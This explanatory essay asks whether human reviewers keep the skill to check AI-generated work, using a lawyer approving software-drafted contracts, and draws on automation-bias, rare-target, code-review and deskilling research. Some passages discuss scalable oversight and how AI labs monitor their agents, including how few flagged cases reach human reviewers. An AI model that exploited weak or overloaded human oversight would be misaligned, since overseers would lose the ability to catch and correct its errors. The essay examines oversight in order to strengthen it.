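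## Whether checking needs the skill of doing

A lawyer who could no longer write a sound supply contract from scratch might still notice mistakes in a software-generated draft, just as editors catch bad sentences in novels they could not have written.

### Reasons to think checking would survive

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though people can quickly tell whether it works.

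Jan Leike, another AI researcher, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his reasons for optimism in a 2022 post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He said this held across many fields, including alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. He wanted AI systems to do much of that research, so people would have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

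Reviewing might also teach the lawyer things that drafting didn't. If she used to write 30 contracts a year and now reads 300, she sees far more ways of wording an indemnity than she would have thought of herself.

A checklist can make up for some of what a reviewer has forgotten. Suppose the firm tells reviewers to find every cap on liability, list the payments it covers, and look for an exception for each indemnity. A reviewer who does this will notice that the oven contract is missing an exception, even if she has forgotten why it belongs there.

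Gan and Gan also argue that a firm doesn't have to preserve every task that taught its staff to check. They suggest that simulations or practice diagnoses might replace routine work, and cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. But trainees in a simulator usually practise the procedure themselves rather than review someone else's work, so this research is better evidence for simulated practice than for reviewing as a way to practise.

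### A wrong date, a hidden conflict and a missing clause

How much these arguments should reassure the oven maker depends on the error. Suppose the client's emails say that deliveries start on 1 March and the draft says 1 May. Drafting experience barely helps here, because anyone who carefully compares the emails with the draft can find the mistake, including the finance director who has never read an indemnity.

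The cap that limits the indemnity is harder to find because each clause reads well on its own, so a reviewer has to know that one can affect the other. A firm could teach that in an afternoon, and the checklist would remind people to look. But the limit may not look like a cap. A definition on page 3 might say that "losses" means only the cost of replacing a faulty element, which would leave the oven maker to pay for the bakery. Someone who has drafted many indemnities may recognise this definition as the limit, while a reviewer searching for the word "cap" would miss it.

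Suppose the contract says nothing about recalls. A year later the oven maker learns that a batch of elements is faulty, before any has caught fire, and has to recall 4,000 ovens at $150 each. The indemnity doesn't cover this $600,000 because there has been no fire. The client was thinking about fires, so its emails never mentioned a recall, and the draft is internally consistent. A lawyer who has seen another client pay for a recall might ask who would pay for one under this contract.

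She could then add recalls to the firm's checklist, and a trainee could find the next missing recall clause. Checklists are good at passing on what people learned from earlier failures, but they don't help with a problem that nobody at the firm has met. A new kind of product or deal will bring some problems like that.

People who want to hand research over to AI make a similar distinction. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

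### The case that checking is often hard

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people generally overestimate how well they can check what others make for them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he uses the things he has bought for his house as examples, including his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He would have missed the flaw in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it.

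Some readers disagreed. One said that research into popular products mostly revealed good features they hadn't known about. They added that buyers have little time to investigate and can still improve their lives by buying something imperfect. This is a fair defence of shopping, since someone who can't build a refrigerator is better off with a slightly bad one than with none.

But it also shows that the oven maker gains little from the principle that checking is easier than doing. The oven maker needs the lawyer to be good enough to find the error, and checking a contract can be easier than drafting it but still too hard for that lawyer.

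In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that people aren't very good at finding all the bugs in code and would struggle to evaluate a large program written by AI. His solution was to have another AI model point out possible bugs, because it is much easier for a person to judge a suspected bug than to find it.

If a colleague told the lawyer that the cap limits the indemnity, she would probably see the problem within a minute, even if she hadn't drafted a contract in ten years. But the software hasn't highlighted either clause, so she has to find the problem before she can judge it. Leike and Wentworth disagree about how far people can delegate, but neither gives much reason to expect her to find an error that nobody has pointed out.

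One reader of Wentworth's post also noted that people who write their own code can stick to methods they know well, while reviewers have to understand whatever methods the author chose. Another replied that a good reviewer sends back anything too hard to follow, so the dangerous errors are the ones a reviewer misses while feeling confident. The lawyer can ask for a simpler version of a convoluted clause, but a missing recall clause won't confuse her, so she may overlook it.

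### People who controlled a system before they watched it

These arguments rest on examples that each side chose. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) tested directly whether people who have done a task are better at watching a machine do it. An earlier conference report, *The Internal Model*, apparently describes the same experiment in more detail.

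Eighteen students either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded, so that whoever was steering had to act further in advance to keep it steady. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they missed it, the system returned to normal after about six seconds.

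| Group | First three days | Next three days |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, then watched | Steered with the joystick | Watched the autopilot |
| Watched, then controlled | Watched the autopilot | Steered with the joystick |
| Only watched | Watched the autopilot | Watched the autopilot |

The students detected changes faster and more accurately when they were steering than when they were watching. Those who steered for the first three days were also better at watching afterwards than students who were watching for the first time. For students who only watched, the first three days brought no measurable benefit in the next three. Watching first gave students only a small advantage when they began steering, and it had disappeared by the second day.

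This is good support for the critics, because doing the task improved later checking and checking alone did not. But each group had only about six students, and the main statistical test in the conference report compares the former controllers with people new to watching, not with the students who had already watched for three days. Watching was also of some use as practice, since people who watched improved from one day to the next within a session.

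The results are also hard to apply to the lawyer. Kessel and Wickens thought that people who steered could feel through their hands that the cursor was responding differently, and a lawyer gets no such signal from a clause. They tested the former controllers within days, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last after ten years without steering. The results are more relevant to the younger colleague, who has never drafted, than to the lawyer, who used to draft.

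### When doing the work gets in the way

A few years earlier, an experiment with professional pilots had found the opposite. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, describes this 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, in which 15 pilots landed a simulator with no visibility. Sometimes the autopilot steered, sometimes the pilots did, and sometimes they shared the steering. The pilots took longer to notice failures in the part of the steering they were handling themselves, and they missed failures only in that part.

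Gawron finds Rouse's explanation for the conflict plausible. Rouse suggested that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them extra clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Following a target with a cursor probably does both. But landing an aircraft without seeing the runway takes so much attention that letting the autopilot do part of the work may help the pilot notice a fault.

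The two experiments also differed in their participants' experience. Ephrath and Curry's pilots all knew how to fly by hand, so their results show only whether steering at that moment helped. Kessel and Wickens compared people who had steered before with people who hadn't. Both results could be right if the best checker is someone who knows how to do the work but doesn't have to do it while checking.

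That describes the lawyer in the first year after the software arrives. She can still draft well, and she has more attention to spare because she isn't writing. A firm that tested her then might find that she catches more errors than before. That would be weak evidence of how later reviewers will do, as with the first monitors Bainbridge described.

### Programmers who learned with and without AI

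Finding errors in code is closer to the lawyer's work than watching a cursor is. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year. None had used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. One had to print each passing second while other parts ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones.

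Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant based on GPT-4o and able to write complete answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers later checked screen recordings.

In the quiz, people had to explain the ideas behind Trio and read and find errors in code that used it. They didn't have to write any code, so the quiz measured skills that reviewers need rather than the ability to produce the work. The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They weren't clearly faster at the programming tasks, but all of them finished, while four of the 26 who worked without AI did not.

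The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, people learn to find mistakes partly by making them, and a reviewer who only receives finished work doesn't get that practice. The researchers hadn't planned to compare question types, so this result deserves less confidence than the difference in total scores.

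The programmers without AI did better on average at every level of experience, including those with at least seven years of coding. Experience with older tools apparently didn't teach programmers the new one. An experienced programmer who lets AI handle each new library may still be good at checking familiar code but unable to judge the code the team now uses.

### How the programmers used the assistant

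Programmers with the same assistant got very different results, depending on what they asked it to do.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
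| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then had the AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The best evidence here for approval roles comes from the two people with the highest average. Like the four who delegated everything, they let the AI write the code, but they then asked it questions until they understood the code. A lawyer might learn from a draft in the same way by asking why each clause was there and checking the answers.

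Two people are too few to settle this, and they chose to ask those questions. They may already have been more curious or better at learning, and might have scored well with any method. If a firm required every reviewer to question the software, the reviewers might still learn very little.

Programmers who kept asking the AI to check their code had the lowest quiz scores, which suggests they learned the least. This is worrying for a firm that wants reviewers to use a second program to check the first one's work. But programmers who were already struggling may have asked for more help, and they would have done badly on the quiz anyway.

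The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show whether people forget how to check work they once checked well. It also didn't include anyone whose whole job was to approve code. Like the cursor experiment, it mainly supports the fear that beginners will never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, because people don't have to think as much about what to ask.

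### How far experience protects against wrong advice

A reviewer with the right knowledge still has to use it when the machine gives a wrong answer. Gawron describes an experiment in which people looked for engine malfunctions while doing other tasks. They detected 70% when they handled the engine task themselves but less than 40% when they monitored an automated system. Pilots detected less than 60%. If that figure also comes from the automated condition, experience may have helped the pilots, but they still missed more than 40% of the malfunctions.

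Gan and Gan cite a review of automation bias research, which found that experts also follow incorrect advice and miss what the system doesn't flag, and that training and instructions had not prevented this. The experiments with radiologists and mammograms suggest the same. More drafting practice may therefore not stop the lawyer from accepting a bad draft.

Experts may be most at risk just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues say experienced people are especially likely to rely too much on AI in slightly unfamiliar work, as when a skilled programmer uses an agent to write in a new language. The programmer knows enough to follow the code but not enough to know where that language causes trouble. The supply-contract lawyer could have the same problem with a software licence, because the clauses look familiar but customers usually worry about different failures.

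How the machine gives its advice may matter too. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. Both systems gave the same advice, but one made students enter values from the ship's equipment first, while the other did everything automatically. The students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic system. After the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered values worked through new problems more methodically.

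Those students did only part of the diagnosis themselves, but that seems to have been enough to teach them a better method, so a reviewer may not have to return to full production work to learn how to check. One experiment with students is limited evidence, but the result fits the difference between programmers who questioned the AI's code and those who only pasted it in.

### Which errors need recent experience

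The critics are right that some checking depends on experience, but the claim that "reviewers must keep doing the work" is too broad. A reviewer can catch some errors just by comparing carefully, and others with knowledge from a course, a checklist or the latest judgments. The table applies this to the oven contract, and is based on reasoning about the errors rather than a test of lawyers.

| Error | What a reviewer needs to find it | Is recent drafting experience necessary? |
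|---|---|---|
| Delivery date differs from the emails | Both documents and enough care to compare them | No |
| A clearly labelled cap limits the indemnity | Training in how the clauses interact, or a checklist | No |
| A definition limits the indemnity in unfamiliar wording | Practice in recognising what different wordings do | Probably helpful |
| A clause relies on an old reading of the law | Knowledge of recent judgments | No, if the reviewer keeps up with them |
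| Nobody has thought about recalls | Experience of a recall, or a warning from someone who has it | No, but some experience of failed deals is |

Recent practice matters less than one might expect for catching some of the hardest errors. A lawyer who saw a recall nearly bankrupt a client fifteen years ago may remember it better than anything she drafted last month, while a newly qualified lawyer who drafts every day may never have seen a recall. To catch a drafting error that would matter in a recall, the firm needs someone who has seen deals fail, even if she no longer drafts.

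The best reason to keep the lawyer drafting is that she has to check unfamiliar wording. To see that a definition takes away what an indemnity promises, she has to work out what the words do rather than match them to a list. Drafting gives her practice at this because she has to choose between wordings with different effects. Reading may too, if she stops to work out the effects herself, but the software lets her approve the clause without doing so.

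None of these experiments shows that reviewing alone maintains the ability to find simple errors or errors that take experience to find. The students who had steered were still better at detecting changes while they watched the autopilot, but they watched for only three days, and the students who had never steered had no skill from steering to maintain.

Wrong dates are less of a worry, because each contract gives the lawyer another chance to practise comparing documents. Missing clauses are a greater worry. If the oven maker recalls its ovens three years after she approved the contract and another lawyer handles the dispute, she may never hear about it, and she will go on approving contracts that don't mention recalls.

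## Whether the cause is lost skill or lack of time, attention and incentive

If the lawyer misses the definition that limits the indemnity, she may still have the skill to catch it. She may have had thirty other contracts to approve that day, nearly all of them sound, and a partner who praises her for clearing them quickly. On this view, reviewers start approving work without properly checking it in their first week, while they still have the skill to check it, because of how employers set up the job.

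### Doctors who spent about a second on each claim

Many American states require one of a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a program called PXDX at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. The program checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

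At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. A later article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, says that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes each, the PXDX claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for the two months. The former paediatrician who developed the system told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

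The doctors also had little reason to slow down. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. A doctor who signed a bad denial would probably never hear about it, because few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5% to do so, and PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials insurers issued in 2021.

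Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that no patient was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Two members later sued in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules by failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Their complaint repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the complaint gives only their side of the case.

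If the reporting is right, more medical skill would have changed almost nothing. The doctors were licensed, and one had been a medical director at Cigna for over 30 years. He may have lost a lot of clinical skill in that time, but nobody could tell from denials he approved without reading the files.

One patient's appeal suggests that lack of time isn't the only problem. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one required a test. An outside doctor read the record and decided the test was justified. The second Cigna doctor may have lacked judgement or been reluctant to overrule a colleague, and the letter doesn't show which.

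### Missing errors because they are rare

The lawyer at least reads her forty pages. But most of the drafts she reads are fine, and people are worse at finding things that seldom turn up, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using searches like those airport screeners do when they look for knives in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only one search in a hundred did.

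They explain it with two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence they need before they say that a target is there. Both depend on H, the share of targets the person catches, and F, the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the lawyer catches 90% of faulty contracts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, her d′ is about 2.6 and her c is 0. If errors then become rare and she grows reluctant to object, she might catch only 70% of the faulty contracts but wrongly flag just 2% of the sound ones. Her c would rise to about 0.8, but her d′ would stay at about 2.6, meaning she can tell sound contracts from faulty ones as well as before. If she had lost skill instead, she might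 catch 70% while still wrongly flagging 10%, and her d′ would fall to 1.8.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards saying that nothing was there, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

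The best evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. So more than half of the cancers missed in routine work were ones that expert readers could usually find under other conditions. The remaining 12% may have been too faint for anyone to see, or may have needed more skill.

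The effect could be weaker or stronger with contracts than with these images. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right. The lawyer almost never learns this, so rarity alone may not make her as reluctant to object as the laboratory results suggest. But each particular error is much rarer than errors in general, which could strengthen the effect. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A missing recall clause might be that rare. Some of the players' misses may reflect a lack of skill, though, because they get little practice at recognising items they hardly ever see.

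### Minds that drift and hands that click

Mind wandering may be part of the explanation, along with reluctance to object. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more Ts when the Ts were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of that difference. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, and they used a very simple task. But the result fits Casner and colleagues' experiment, in which pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors.

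People in this experiment also raised more false alarms when their minds wandered. A lawyer's d′ could therefore fall because of inattention, so a firm can't conclude from a lower d′ alone that the lawyer has lost skill.

Habit may contribute too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes research in which people who repeatedly answered that no target was there got used to that response and began to give it too soon. The lawyer, who clicks "approve" on nearly every contract, could fall into the same habit.

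Software adds automation bias to these problems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as further evidence that experts are prone to it too.

### Policies that assume people can check

Green collected 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All three groups rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do this reliably.

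Even nominal human involvement may satisfy the rules against solely automated decisions, which gives agencies an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the algorithm produces. Giving officials real discretion doesn't reliably help. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule algorithms that assess defendants, often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and Green considers most of these overrides harmful.

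Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and shift blame onto junior staff. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and get public approval before using it.

Green gives a strong argument against assuming that a human reviewer makes a system safe, but it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. Green surveyed policies and drew on other people's experiments, many of which concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. A judge can't check that by reading the file, whereas the lawyer can work out from the contract itself that a cap limits an indemnity. Green also mentions a study in which child welfare workers did override many of an algorithm's errors.

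### Reviewers whose workload doubled

When AI speeds up programming, each reviewer can end up with more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes completed per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company had also gained developers, so the total number of changes roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

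| Share of all changes | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Accepted into the product | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and let the extra changes through. If they had mainly been losing skill, one might expect them to comment on fewer changes. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, and a comment need not identify an error. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, so reviewers' skills may have been fading at the same time.

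Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, stayed flat as a share of all changes. He and his colleagues take this as evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is reasonable because a change that breaks the product soon after release is likely to be reversed quickly. The proportion of changes accepted is weaker evidence, since it would stay high if reviewers approved everything.

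A flat revert rate doesn't show that reviewers were still finding errors. If a company goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 and still reverses 2% of them, reversals rise from 20 to 40. People also reverse only the faults they notice, so the rate leaves out a security hole that nobody has found. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss some defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The rate may also have stayed flat because the code improved, because AI reviewers caught what people missed, or because human review had caught few serious faults to begin with, in which case the company would lose little by doing less of it.

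This company encouraged AI use and set no spending limits, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, changes with traces of AI were less likely to receive human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where outsiders can contribute code, most changes made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

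### How to tell the causes apart

A firm can separate lack of skill from lack of time or attention by putting a contract with a known error in a lawyer's ordinary workload. If she misses the error, the firm gives her another contract with an equally difficult error, along with a free afternoon and the whole negotiation file, and tells her that something is seriously wrong. If she finds this error, she has the skill, and she probably missed the first one for lack of time or attention. If she misses it too, she lacks the skill. She should have to name the clause and explain what it could cost the client, because otherwise she could pass by objecting to everything.

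Giving her the free afternoon without the warning would show how much the extra time helps by itself. To find out whether she sees problems but keeps quiet, the firm could ask her privately what she would change if nobody minded the delay. The test can't show whether she has *lost* a skill unless the firm also knows how well she did before. The warning also helps her, because a lawyer who knows something is missing may think of recalls when she otherwise wouldn't.

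Suppose she takes the test with 20 errors in her first year of approving drafts. She finds 6 on ordinary days and 15 when she has time and a warning, so at least 9 of her 14 misses were not due to lack of skill. Five years later, she finds 5 on ordinary days but only 8 with time and a warning. Her ordinary results have hardly changed, but her best result has fallen by nearly half. A firm that looked only at ordinary days would conclude that deskilling was not a problem, because overload already kept her from using most of her skill in the first year.

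The usual remedies should also have different effects depending on the cause. The predictions in this table come from reasoning about each cause, not from a trial with lawyers.

| If the main cause is | More time | More frequent errors | Rewards for finding errors | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain unless she can slow down | Little gain |
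| Poor attention | Small gain | Large gain, with more false alarms | Some gain | Little gain |
| No reason to object | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain |
| Lost skill | Little gain | Little gain at first | Little gain | Large gain |

Experiments on rare targets support parts of the row on attention. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but it also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues, however, cite other work in which a forced delay made people less reluctant to report a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards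 can also help. Giving reviewers more time but changing nothing else may therefore help less than an employer hopes.

On present evidence, lack of time and attention is the better explanation for most rubber stamping. Cigna's doctors and the software company's reviewers had far too much to approve, and the radiologists found cancers in one setting that had been missed in another. But lack of time and attention can't easily explain why the accountant was unsure how to do a task after 15 years at her firm, or why the pilots made navigation errors when navigating was their immediate task. Nobody has yet given reviewers in approval roles the two-part test over several years, so we don't know how much each cause contributes.

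### How overload can lead to lost skill

The two explanations can also both be true, because approving work in a hurry gives professionals little useful practice at checking it. If the lawyer has an hour for the oven contract, she can work out how each definition affects the indemnity, but in five minutes she can only check that the clauses look familiar. She may approve thousands of contracts this way and learn almost nothing from them.

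As a reviewer's skill fades, the same workload takes her longer. If she once needed 30 minutes to check a contract properly and now needs 45, she can do only 10 proper checks in an eight-hour day instead of 16. She also finds fewer errors, so errors seem rarer to her than they are, and she may check less carefully as a result.

Overload can also drive out the people who have the skill. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry. It describes experts who spend hours correcting a report that a colleague produced with AI in under half an hour, and who sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. Tate and Yang warn that if these experts burn out and resign, employers may replace them with junior staff who trust the software more and approve its work faster. Their warning is opinion based on a few organisations' experience, but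 the result would resemble what happened at NASA, where less experienced engineers took over the monitoring.

The law firm might therefore preserve more of the lawyer's skill by halving her workload in her first year than by waiting five years. She could use the extra time early on to work out what the clauses do. After five years, she may spend it rereading them without seeing what is wrong.

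## Whether better automated checks make human skill unnecessary

The firm has a reason to protect the lawyer's skill only if it still needs her to find errors. A second program could compare every cap with every indemnity before a contract goes out, and it would check the fortieth contract of the week as thoroughly as the first. If it also found more errors than she does, the firm might lose nothing by letting her drafting skill decline.

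### The case for letting the skill go

People have given up many skills without much harm. Engineers used to multiply with slide rules, and bookkeepers added long columns of figures in their heads. Few of their successors could do either well, but few people think their work is worse for it. Calculators make fewer mistakes than people, rarely break down, and are easy to replace. The decline in airline pilots' radio navigation skills would also be harmless if the flight computer never failed.

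Automated checks are also improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which an AI model tries to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), fewer people now come and one team has stopped holding them. The company links this to AI agents, which its staff say are very good at finding such faults.

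People get less done when they spend time keeping in practice. If the lawyer used to draft 30 contracts a year and now reviews 300, each one she drafts by hand takes the time of ten reviews. Programmers may lose even more output. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the summer of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September. More code isn't necessarily better code, but an engineer who spends a day writing code by hand gives up a lot of output.

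The firm could also protect its clients without relying on anyone's skill. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation whose automated checker fails may be able to use a second checker, delay the decision or suspend the service. It may then need little or no human skill in reserve. The oven maker would probably rather wait two days for the software to come back than have an out-of-practice lawyer approve the contract on time.

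A second program protects less than it seems to, because it can miss the same errors as the first. If two programs each miss 10 errors in 100, and their misses are unrelated, only about one error in 100 gets past both. But if both were trained on contracts that never mention recalls, they will miss the same recall clause, and the second program won't help.

### What AI companies still ask people to do

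AI companies have a good reason to stop relying on human checks, because people slow them down. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

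Both companies nevertheless said in September 2026 that people supervised the work. OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

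Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In that share of the work, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude works fully autonomously.

These figures describe who does the work but don't show how many errors people catch. An OpenAI researcher who steps in may be correcting a serious mistake or only explaining what they originally wanted. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data may not show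 whether human oversight can keep pace with automated research.

The companies would presumably drop such time-consuming supervision if they thought it added nothing. They may also keep it to have someone responsible, which doesn't require skill. The share of work that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a description of what people did in September may soon be out of date.

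People already do very little of the checking when Anthropic monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour. Each week, its software flags about 100,000 records of the agents' activity for further automated review and passes only about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. This monitoring is not meant to find mistakes in the research, but its reviewers, like the lawyer who gets only the unusual contracts, have hardly any ordinary cases to practise on.

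Anthropic is also hiring fewer junior technical staff, who might learn to check this work. Their share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, while hiring managers came to value judgement above specific technical expertise. The company can hire people with that judgement for now, because plenty of engineers learned to program before AI did most of the programming.

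### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have built a mathematical model of this choice. An organisation has an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and staff who find errors the checker misses. Their skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. In each period it decides how much to spend, aiming to minimise the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors.

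The managers in this model know that skill fades, and in the main example they bear the whole loss from every missed error. The accounting firm's staff lost their skill partly because nobody noticed it fading, but an organisation in the model may choose to let skill fade, knowing the consequences.

Gan and Gan measure detection with d′, the index of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. They assume that each source of evidence is independent of the others. Independent sources then add up once d′ is squared:

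d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

In their example, the baseline is 0.25, which represents what a person would notice without special training. The weakest working checker adds 2.25, the best adds 16, and one that has stopped working adds nothing. Reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work in every case.

The formula shows why good software makes skill less valuable. Suppose the staff have 2 units of skill and could gain a third unit through practice.

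| Automated checker | Errors found with 2 units of skill | Errors found with 3 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 44.2% | 56.3% | About 12 points |
| Weakest | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Best | 99.6% | 99.7% | About 0.1 points |

*Calculated from the model's formula*

The extra unit costs the same in every row, but it prevents 75 missed errors in every 1,000 with the weakest checker and about one with the best. The organisation with the best checker would pay for the third unit mainly in case the checker fails, and has to weigh the cost against how often that happens.

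Gan and Gan calculated what an organisation using each of three checkers would do after a long time without a failure, and what would happen if the checker then stopped working.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
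| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

*Simulated results*

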